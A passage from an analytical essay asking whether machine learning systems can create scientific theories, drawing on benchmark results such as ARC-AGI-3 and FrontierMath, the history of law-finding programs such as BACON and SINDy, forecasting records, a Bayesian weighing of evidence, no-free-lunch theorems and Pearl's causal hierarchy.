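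Which harness is fairer depends on the question being asked. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play badly, so the lower score partly measures note-taking. But the Standard harness is the same for all models, and it requires them to write what they have learned in words or symbols that people can read.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The harness mattered a lot for Astra, so these scores can be compared with its 62.7% only if they come from the same harness. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the 2019 puzzles and 81.7% on their harder successors, but only 2.55% on the games. A system can evidently be good at finding a rule in examples it is given without being good at finding one by experiment.

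### What the games test

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of scope because its private games differ in kind from the public ones. It also involves intervention, since players learn what a key does by pressing it, but they don't have to say what would happen if the game had different rules. It involves transfer only within a single game, when a later level requires something the player learned in an earlier one.

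The score doesn't require economy or articulation, so one has to look for them in what the models write. Astra wrote very compact notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which ARC Prize describes as a symbolic model of the game. However, the examples ARC Prize prints record positions, controls and planned moves, so they are better evidence of excellent bookkeeping than of a few principles with many consequences. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 formulated equations for reflection without help, which is closer to a principle.

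Harnesses that let a model write programs give better evidence of articulation, because people can inspect a rule written as a program but can't inspect hidden reasoning in the same way. In one game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Zeng and colleagues built a harness around this idea, in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it (they ran Sol once at a lower setting, then used its highest setting to repeat any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score).

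But the researchers reported those scores themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified them. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and a harness made for these games contains some of its designers' thinking. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one specially written harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

Nobody tells the player the rules, but a model that wins has recovered rules that the designers wrote. The designers used only notions that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The games are also fully deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, but it admits that it was wrong to expect models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win. In the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions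 than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

### Problems from research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and that a system is very unlikely to guess. Tier 4, the hardest group, contains problems at the level of mathematical research. A system can spend a long time on each one, but only its final answer counts.

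When Tier 4 of FrontierMath launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. On these 43, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 according to QbitAI, and 98% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The two scores come from different sets of problems, and a correct solution would have been marked wrong if the official answer was wrong. But this can't explain much of the rise. Even if nobody could have got credit for 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, the early score on the remaining problems would have been only about 9%.

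A high score is strong evidence that a system can use existing theories. The system has to show transfer by choosing which parts of mathematics apply to an unfamiliar problem and combining them correctly over many steps. Because the problems are unpublished, recall is unlikely to be enough. But marking only the answer doesn't test articulation, since a system could reach the right number through a faulty argument or by spotting a pattern in small cases. The test also doesn't require the system to produce a new concept or theory. Proofs of previously unproved results are a separate kind of evidence.

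### Programs that search for laws

A much older line of research tried to find laws directly. Starting in the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a series of programs called BACON, which used a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, BACON calculated their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. If the result hardly varied, it reported a law. Here are the steps for three planets, where a is a planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance, and T is its orbital period in years.

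| | a | T | a / T | a² / T | a³ / T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (a) and period (T) rise together, so BACON divides a by T. This ratio falls as a rises, so it multiplies the ratio by a to get a² / T. Because a² / T rises as a / T falls, it multiplies them to get a³ / T², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Unlike the planet program, BACON was not given a formula with an unknown exponent. But repeated multiplication and division produce little except powers, so its rules of thumb were also a strong inductive bias.

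People also told BACON which quantities to compare, though a later version could add some. That version was given the electric currents for various batteries and wires, each identified only by name. It assigned a number to each battery and each wire, in effect voltage and conductance, and used these numbers to recover Ohm's law. The same method could assign a number to Jupiter, but nothing in the program would connect that number with the weight of a stone there.

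*Symbolic regression* is the general name for a search for a short formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula that someone has chosen, whereas symbolic regression varies the formula too. The difficulty is how many formulas there are. With the four operations of arithmetic and three symbols to combine, one can write 36 formulas that use a single operation, about 31 million that use five, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ that use ten (counting a + b and b + a separately). Many programs look for the formula f with the lowest value of

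error(f) + λ × length(f),

where λ is the price of each extra symbol. If λ is zero, the search favours long formulas that fit the errors of measurement, and if it is too high, the search settles for a formula that leaves out real effects.

Eureqa, a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University, explored this space by imitating evolution. It started with random formulas, discarded those that did badly, and made new ones by altering the survivors or swapping parts between them. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson applied the method to recordings of swinging pendulums and found expressions for their energy and equations of motion. They reported that much depended on the variables they supplied. The search tended towards laws of energy when they supplied positions and velocities, and towards equations of motion when they added accelerations.

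SINDy, which Steven Brunton and colleagues published in 2016, replaced the open search with a list of candidates. For an object falling through air at speed v, a researcher might write

dv/dt = c₁ + c₂v + c₃v² + c₄v³ + c₅ sin v.

SINDy fits the five coefficients, sets the small ones to zero and refits the rest until only a few terms remain. With good data on a fast-falling object, c₁ comes out as the acceleration of gravity, c₃ as a negative number for air resistance, and the others as zero. If the researcher had left v² off the list, SINDy could not have found the law. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) name this dependence on the candidate list as the method's weakness.

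AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, made the search easier by breaking the problem into parts. For Newton's law of gravitation, it received a table of the force between two bodies, their masses and their positions. It first used the units of measurement to reduce the number of variables. Then it trained a neural network to imitate the data and tested the network for regularities. For example, if moving both bodies by the same amount leaves the force unchanged, only the distance between them matters, and one variable can replace two. The program recovered all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while Eureqa recovered 71. But they had generated each table from its equation, so the table contained exactly the right variables.

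Symbolic regression has also produced new formulas. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) cite a candidate formula for the concentration of dark matter. They argue that AI for physics has since turned from explicit laws towards pure prediction.

Li and colleagues tried to build a system that would find the variables and the equations together. They simulated the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, once a week throughout Copernicus's life. One neural network turned each pair of directions into a few numbers, a second learned how those numbers change with time, and a third turned them back into directions. Two numbers worked far better than one and nearly as well as three or four. Both were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun, and both changed at a constant rate, so the system had arrived at a Sun-centred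 description from Earth-centred data.

The system still had a good deal of help from the researchers, who chose angles as the data, decided that two numbers were enough, and worked out what those numbers meant by comparing them with angles they already knew. They also simulated the planets moving at constant speed in perfect circles centred on the Sun, although Kepler had found that Mars does not move this way.

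## Does past progress justify expecting theoretical understanding?

In 2012 it was news that a neural network could sort photographs well. By 2026 a language model could solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and many people expect theories to come next. Written out, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Machine learning systems were once unable to do many tasks, including some that experts believed would require abstract thought.
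2. With more data, more computing power and better training methods, systems have learned to do most of these tasks.
3. This improvement will continue.
4. Theoretical understanding lies further along the same path as the tasks already mastered.
5. So machine learning systems will probably acquire theoretical understanding.

Hardly anyone disputes the history in premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 might fail, for example if developers run out of money or data. But even if scores keep rising on every test that developers now report, the conclusion follows only if the methods that raise those scores also lead to theories. This claim is premise 4, the *same-path premise*, and the argument depends mainly on it.

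The planet program from the first section shows how it could be false. If its programmer added thousands of newly discovered asteroids to the training data every year, its errors would shrink and a chart of them would look like excellent progress, but the program would still leave out the mass of the central body. Newton, who had ideas about force and motion that the program lacks, used the same law of Kepler's to work out how gravity weakens with distance. Whether a result is a step towards a theory depends on what else the person or program that has it can do with it, and we can't judge that from the result's accuracy.

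The premise is also much safer for some claims than for others. Models that solve research-level mathematics problems already use theories, so we don't need a forecast to believe that machines can use them. The dispute is mainly about whether machines can create theories.

### The first step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 and later became disillusioned with the field. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he warned against what he called the fallacy of the first step. People see a computer do something badly that it could not do at all before, and they assume that with patience they will see it done well. Bar-Hillel thought the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than that from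 doing it badly to doing it properly.

Bar-Hillel's example, at a conference in October 1967, was a chess program that plays the first six or seven moves well. He said nobody should conclude from this that it can play the rest of the game. But the day before, the computer scientist Seymour Papert had announced that a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered his opening moves within about a second, always with standard replies. On the tenth move he got bored and played something that experts would not have recommended, and the program thought for a minute and a half and made a terrible blunder.

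One odd move had taken the program out of distribution. Bar-Hillel was right about this program, including that its good openings were no evidence about the rest of its game. But anyone who inferred that computers would never master chess was wrong, as AlphaZero and its predecessors showed. AlphaZero also suggests why it is so hard to recognise a first step at the time. It kept the old idea of searching ahead through possible moves but did not use a book of openings, so only part of the early work turned out to be a step towards it.

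The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent early critic of artificial intelligence, took up Bar-Hillel's term. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his description of the fallacy as the belief that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". She also quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey measurably closer to the moon, but it can't go beyond the top of the tree. Hubert Dreyfus thought AI would reach a similar limit at common sense.

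Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that narrow and general intelligence need not lie on one continuum. People described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps towards general intelligence. Her example of progress that stalled is the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which applied rules that human specialists had written down. They worked on familiar cases but failed on new ones, because the rules left out a great deal of ordinary knowledge that the specialists relied on without being aware of it.

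Optimists' early predictions about AI were badly wrong. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Herbert Simon, who later helped to create BACON, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted robots like those of science fiction within ten or fifteen years.

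Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the field advanced in relatively narrow areas. That description fits poorly with newer models that translate, program and prove theorems with one set of weights, which weakens her argument about general intelligence. It weakens the same argument about theories less, because a system could be broad by having a separate heuristic for each task, and more breadth of that sort would bring it no closer to a small set of principles.

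### Is there a single scale?

Saying that theoretical understanding lies "further along" assumes that machines acquire abilities in some order. They don't follow the obvious one, which is how hard the abilities are for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get adult performance from a computer on an intelligence test, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is a problem both for enthusiasts who expect machines to work up through easier abilities to theories and for anyone who thinks machines must master everyday life before they can do physics.

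Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that any single figure for a system's intelligence is arbitrary, because there are very many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them against each other.

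Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how we weight their abilities. Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 on prediction and 20 on what-if questions, while system B scores 60 on both. If prediction counts for 70% of the total, A beats B by 69 to 60. If the two abilities count equally, B beats A by 60 to 55. We can't tell from the systems which weighting is right. Real systems can also be strong in one ability and weak in another that sounds similar. Inkling 2 Small scores nearly 100% on the ARC puzzles of 2019 but below 3% on the games of 2026.

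This removes one easy argument for the same-path premise, that a system which keeps getting more intelligent must eventually acquire every intellectual ability. The premise could still be true, because it requires only that the kind of training which improves prediction and problem-solving also improves the ability to form theories. Two abilities can improve together without being measures of the same thing, just as height and shoe size increase together in children.

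Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise the sceptics just as strongly. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet an image classifier gives it an absurd label. Later experiments suggested that such networks respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see, although many critics had taken the errors as proof that the networks had learned nothing real. Making mistakes that no physicist would make doesn't by itself show that a system lacks a theory, any more than optical illusions show that people can't see.

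### Barriers that fell

People who expect machine learning systems to develop theories can point out that critics have been bad at predicting where progress will stop. In 1967, Bar-Hillel said that, as far as we know, only humans can converse intelligently. He allowed that people might build a machine that could do it if they ever found out what enables them to do it themselves. Language models now converse about almost anything, though their developers never found out what enables people to do so. If the same can happen with theories, we don't need to know how Newton developed his in order to build a machine that can develop them.

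In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robot arms were playing it by the 1980s. But Dreyfus's mistake about ping-pong is weak evidence about whether machines can think abstractly.

The University of Houston news release about Cameron Buckner describes a barrier closer to the subject. In 2018 he said that less than a decade earlier scientists had believed machine learning would stop short of abstract knowledge, and that image-recognising networks had since acquired it. The release doesn't name these scientists, so we can't tell how many there were or exactly what they had ruled out. The knowledge Buckner had in mind, recognising a chair from any angle, is also very different from knowing a scientific law.

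The best-documented case began in February 2021, when Mitchell wrote in the survey *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. This judgement was only about the systems of the day, and results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles supported it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a private set of these puzzles. The best entry solved about 54%, but soon afterwards an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different private set. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

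Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, then asked whether the models had learned the abstractions or only scored well. They used 480 simpler puzzles, each designed around one idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The solver had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. When the puzzles were written out as numbers, o3 got 77% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures.

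Judged by their rules, however, the best models found the intended idea considerably less often than people did. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong answer on the test grid. The score therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas in this format, but it understated their grasp when they received pictures. With pictures, o3 got only about 6% of the grids right, or 29% when it could run programs, yet a substantial share of the models' rules captured the right idea.

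A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids instead of the earlier three. The best model solved 63% of the grids on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would get ten in a row right only about 1% of the time, so the second figure shows that successes cluster on particular puzzles. On perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the puzzles, the model apparently found a rule that held every time, and on many others it had something that worked only for some grids. Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar internal representations in the models even when the rules were otherwise quite different.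 They take this as evidence of stable abstractions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models use those representations to get their answers. All the models tested have publicly downloadable weights, and the best commercial models might do better.

By late 2025, "anywhere close" was plainly out of date as a description of the scores, but much less so of the abstractions. This pattern may be common. Critics choose a task because they think solving it requires a certain ability, and a machine then solves it, sometimes without that ability.

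Any list of fallen barriers is also biased. A claim that machines will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed, so the list includes only the claims that failed. Nobody should be confident that theories are out of reach just because an expert says so, but we can't infer from the barriers that fell whether this one will.

### What the forecasters missed

Forecasts with dates and probabilities avoid that bias, because they can be too high as well as too low. In 2022, a tournament brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to AI developments that later occurred.

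| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

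Forecasts of AI progress were too low again three years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from the end of 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% required solving just five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

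All this is good evidence that benchmark scores will keep improving for longer than experts expect. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions, not all of which were about AI, concerned things that change slowly.

But none of this gives much support to the same-path premise. Extending a trend requires a series of measurements. The MATH benchmark had one in 2022, but nobody has a yearly score for creating theories. Extrapolating from the record of machines proposing new fundamental principles of physics would give a forecast of none next year, since Shalyt and colleagues can't find a single example so far. That forecast would be of very little use, for the same reason that a forecast of machine conversation based on the chatbots of 1967 would have been.

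### The history of physics in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues raise a more unsettling objection, that AI in physics is moving backwards on the path to theoretical understanding. They divide the history of physics into three broad stages. In the first, ancient astronomers made predictions from patterns, such as the Moon's phases falling on nearly the same dates every 19 years. Kepler and others then found mathematical laws that fitted the data. Finally, physicists such as Newton, Maxwell and Einstein developed theories from which such laws can be derived.

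AI seems to have started partway toward theory and then moved away from it. Early programs such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy produced explicit equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, are very accurate but produce no equations. Shalyt and colleagues compare them to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that could predict eclipses without a theory of gravity. They say that if the trend continues, AI may become extraordinarily good at prediction without ever proposing a serious theory of quantum gravity.

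The comparison is partly right, but it depends heavily on which examples one picks. AI Feynman dates from the same year as an early paper on AlphaFold, and researchers have kept improving programs that find equations since then. Opaque predictors also have a long history. In 1988, a year after Langley and Simon's book about BACON, Ning Qian and Terrence Sejnowski used a neural network to predict parts of the structure of proteins. Both kinds of system have existed since at least the 1980s, but attention has shifted from one to the other. Shalyt and colleagues more or less accept this when they refer to the "most visible" contributions.

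AI also didn't really begin at Kepler's stage, since people chose the quantities for BACON to compare. The newer systems also deal with different subjects. The motions of the planets follow a short law, but nobody knows whether protein folding does. Shalyt and colleagues themselves ask whether we have missed the law or whether none exists. If none exists, a predictor without equations is not a step backward.

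Their most important concession is that the reversal is not a universal law and that it reflects human incentives and practical choices. Biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins, so DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict shapes and judged it by its predictions. Methods that rely on a lot of data and computing power are also often more accurate than methods built around human theory. But if nobody asked a system for a theory, its results are not evidence of what would happen if somebody did.

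Language models, the latest step in this history, fit the story of a move away from equations worst of all, because they go back towards them. They write their results in words, formulas and programs, which people can read and check. Shalyt and colleagues count some formulas that language models found for particle scattering as explicit results of the same general kind as Kepler's laws.

They reply that training pulls these models towards the consensus of a field, whereas revolutionary work looks wrong to people who accept that consensus. This is plausible for a model trained to predict text and then to produce answers that human raters prefer. It is less convincing for the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, which rewards any answer that passes an automatic check, however unconventional the reasoning. But no program can check whether a new principle of physics is a good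 idea in the way it can check a sum.

Those who say "AI has been moving away from theories, so it will probably not produce one" are making the same kind of inference from the past that they criticise, and they need their own same-path premise.

### How much should rising scores count?

Both sides agree that the past is some evidence, and Bayes' theorem can show how much. Let H be the hypothesis that the methods behind past progress lead to theoretical understanding, and let E be a new piece of evidence. Then

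P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief in H. Benchmark scores then rise for another year. If H is true, this was very likely, say 0.9. But it was also fairly likely if H is false, say 0.6, because scores rise for many other reasons, such as training on problems that resemble the test. The new probability is

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39%.

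Now suppose that, instead, a system passes a direct test. Researchers put it in a simulated world whose laws they have invented, and it has to state them and predict what would happen if they changed. Even if H is true, today's systems might well not be good enough yet, so the chance of a pass is only 0.5. But a system without any theoretical understanding would hardly ever pass, say with a probability of 0.05. This gives

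0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.185 = 81%.

These numbers are made up for illustration. Whatever the exact figures, the ratio of the two likelihoods determines how much a success changes the odds. The ratio is 1.5 for the benchmarks and 10 for the direct test, even though the direct test was less likely to succeed. The next table starts from 30% each time and changes only the likelihoods.

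| Evidence | If H is true | If H is false | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise, as above | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| Scores rise, according to a believer in the same path | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% |
| Scores rise, according to Dreyfus | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| A system passes the direct test | 0.5 | 0.05 | 81% |
| A system passes after the answers have leaked | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% |

The row for Dreyfus expresses the first step fallacy in numbers. If scores would be just as likely to rise on a path that doesn't lead to theoretical understanding, then their rise is no reason to change one's mind. People who disagree about the same-path premise can therefore watch the same scores rise for years and end up disagreeing more than when they started.

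More charts won't help much either. Six independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together outweigh one direct test, but benchmarks are far from independent. Once one set of mathematics scores has risen sharply, a similar set will almost certainly rise too, whether or not H is true. If the probability of that second rise is 0.95 when H is true and 0.9 when H is false, seeing it raises the probability of H only from 39% to 40%.

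The last row shows the effect of contamination, which lets systems without understanding pass the direct test. With these figures, the test becomes no more informative than one more benchmark. Test designers should therefore worry more about how often a system without a theory would pass than about whether a system with one would.

Failing the direct test would be less informative than a clean pass. It would lower the probability of H from 30% to about 18%, since even a system on the right path had a 50% chance of failing.

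## Is there a reason in principle why learning from data cannot yield theories?

If somebody proved that learning from data never leads to theories, the hypothesis H of the last section would start at 0%, and Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero. Even if a system passed the direct test cleanly, we would only look for a leak. The oldest argument for such a limit comes from the philosopher David Hume, who doubted that past observations justify any conclusion about cases we have not observed.

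### Too many rules fit the data

*The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (Nautilus, 2016) describes a puzzle in which 1 and 4 give 5, 2 and 5 give 12, and 3 and 6 give 21. What do 8 and 11 give? Multiplying the first number by one more than the second fits all three examples and gives 96. Adding both numbers to the previous answer also fits, but gives 40. A third rule multiplies the two numbers, adds one fifth of the sum of 3 and the previous answer, and rounds to the nearest whole number. It fits too, and gives 93. More examples would eliminate some rules, but infinitely many would always remain.

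In 1996 David Wolpert turned this worry into the first *no-free-lunch theorems*. To see how they work, imagine a world in which only five experiments are possible and each results in 0 or 1. A law of nature for this world is a complete list of five results, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible laws. Suppose a learner sees the first three results, which are all 1. Four laws still fit, because the last two results may be 11, 10, 01 or 00. Across these four laws, a learner that expects the pattern to continue and predicts 11 gets half of its predictions right, and so does a learner that predicts 00.

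*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that if all laws are equally probable and each experiment has k possible results, every learner is wrong about a fraction (k − 1) / k of the unseen cases on average, the same as blind guessing.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the result to scientists. If one scientist produces more accurate theories than another in some universes, the other does correspondingly better in the rest, even if all these universes have produced exactly the same data so far. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer theories that do well when tested on new experiments. Averaged over all universes, a scientist who always chose the theory that did worst in such tests would do as well as one who always chose the theory that did best.

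So the theorem applies to Newton as much as to a neural network. If it showed that machines can't find theories, it would show that people can't either. People can find them because our universe has order, whereas the theorem's average includes a vast number of universes that have none. The rule for the stone in the shaft, for example, replaced 700 bits of data with about 100. Of all possible 700-bit records, fewer than one in 10¹⁸⁰ has a description that short. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) therefore argues that the theorem's practical importance depends on how well a learner's inductive bias matches real problems. Where the data have short descriptions, a preference for short descriptions is a sufficient bias.

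Wolpert replies that such arguments don't refute the theorem, because they assume that simple laws are more probable. He adds that we can't choose a learner just from knowing that the world is uneven. He is right on both points. Preferring simple rules works because of what our world is like, and mathematics can't guarantee that it will keep working. But physicists manage without that guarantee, and nobody has given a reason why machines should need it. For a particular machine, it matters whether its bias leads it to laws or to heuristics, and only experiments can settle that.

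### Seeing, doing and imagining

A more specific argument comes from causation. Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches them with seeing, doing and imagining. Here are the three levels applied to poor sleep and headaches.

| Level | Activity | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How common are headaches among people who slept well? |
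| Intervention | Doing | How common would headaches be if we made everyone sleep well? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | This woman slept badly and has a headache. Would she have one if she had slept well? |

Suppose a survey of 100 people gives these results.

| | Headache | No headache |
|---|---|---|
| Slept badly | 40 | 10 |
| Slept well | 10 | 40 |

In one causal model, poor sleep causes headaches. Half of all people sleep badly for reasons unrelated to headaches, and 80% of them get a headache, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a rival model, headaches cause poor sleep. Half of all people have a headache for reasons unrelated to sleep, and 80% of them sleep badly, compared with 20% of everyone else. Both models predict exactly the numbers in the survey, so a million more responses in the same proportions would not help us choose between them. But the models differ on what would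 happen if everyone took a pill that guaranteed a good night's sleep and did nothing else. Headaches would fall from 50% to 20% under the first model and stay at 50% under the second.

Knowing the results of interventions doesn't settle counterfactual questions either. Suppose experiments confirm the sleep model, with headaches in 80% of people after a bad night and 20% after a good one. Perhaps 20% of people would have a headache either way, 20% would have none either way, and 60% would have one only after a bad night. Or perhaps 80% would have one only after a bad night and 20% only after a good one. Both possibilities fit the results. For the woman in the table, the chance that a good night would have prevented her headache is 75% (60 / 80) in the first case and 100% in the second, and nobody can rerun that night with better sleep to find out whether it would have.

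Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer all the questions at the next. "Almost never" here means that if we picked a causal model at random, the probability that its observations alone determined the results of every intervention would be zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar result by a different mathematical route. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to coarser descriptions of a system, which matters because most theories leave out detail.

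Making the network bigger doesn't solve this problem. Xia and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that for almost any true causal model, some neural model reproduces all the observations perfectly but is wrong about interventions. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that a network's internal representation of observations isn't enough to answer every causal question. Pearl (2018) had already concluded in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that passive observation can't yield knowledge of interventions "regardless of how big the data".

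The mistake can get the direction of an effect wrong, as well as its size. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients who take a drug survive more often than those who don't, by 43 percentage points, because doctors are good at choosing the patients it will help. But if everybody took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

The physician William Farr found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air that collected in low places. But the low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. His records fitted both explanations, which imply different outcomes for a household on low ground that gets clean water. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that a machine trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak well but could not have arrived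 at a waterborne microbe, because the records had no variable for one. A learner can add an unrecorded quantity, as a later version of BACON did with voltage, but inferring a number for each district falls far short of inferring a microbe. People didn't discover the microbe from those records either. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch developed germ theory using microscopes and culture dishes.

### What a learner can do about it

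The causal hierarchy theorem applies to learners that have only observations and make no causal assumptions. Even modest assumptions can help. If the survey asked about Monday night's sleep and Tuesday's headaches, we could drop the headache model, since a headache can't spoil the previous night's sleep (though something else, such as stress, might still cause both). Xia and colleagues likewise find that a neural model can sometimes correctly predict the effects of interventions if researchers build in assumptions about which variables may affect which.

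Newton couldn't move a planet to see what happened, yet his theory was right about what would happen under changed conditions. He drew on pendulum experiments and assumed that the same force acts on stones and moons. The theorem allows for a correct guess of this kind, but it implies that the observations alone could not have settled whether the guess was correct.

A system can also learn by acting. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things. Models that play ARC-AGI-3 likewise learn what its keys do by pressing them, so their data include the results of interventions.

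A language model that only reads is a harder case, because it learns passively but much of what it reads describes experiments. The sentence "we gave everyone the pill, and half of them still had headaches" is an observation of text, but it also reports an intervention. A model that learns from it can reject the sleep model without giving anyone a pill. Most scientists know about most experiments in the same way. The reports may be wrong, and they can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has done. New theories often need such experiments, so a system that creates theories may have to design some and get them carried out.

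### What capable agents must have learned

Other theorems support the opposite conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best decisions under a large enough set of changes to that environment. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices.

The headache survey can illustrate the method. An agent has to bet on whether a randomly chosen person has a headache. We give a random fraction q of people a drug that always causes one, and everyone else gets the sleeping pill. The agent knows q but gets no new data. If the sleep model is true, headaches reach 50% when

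q + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.5,

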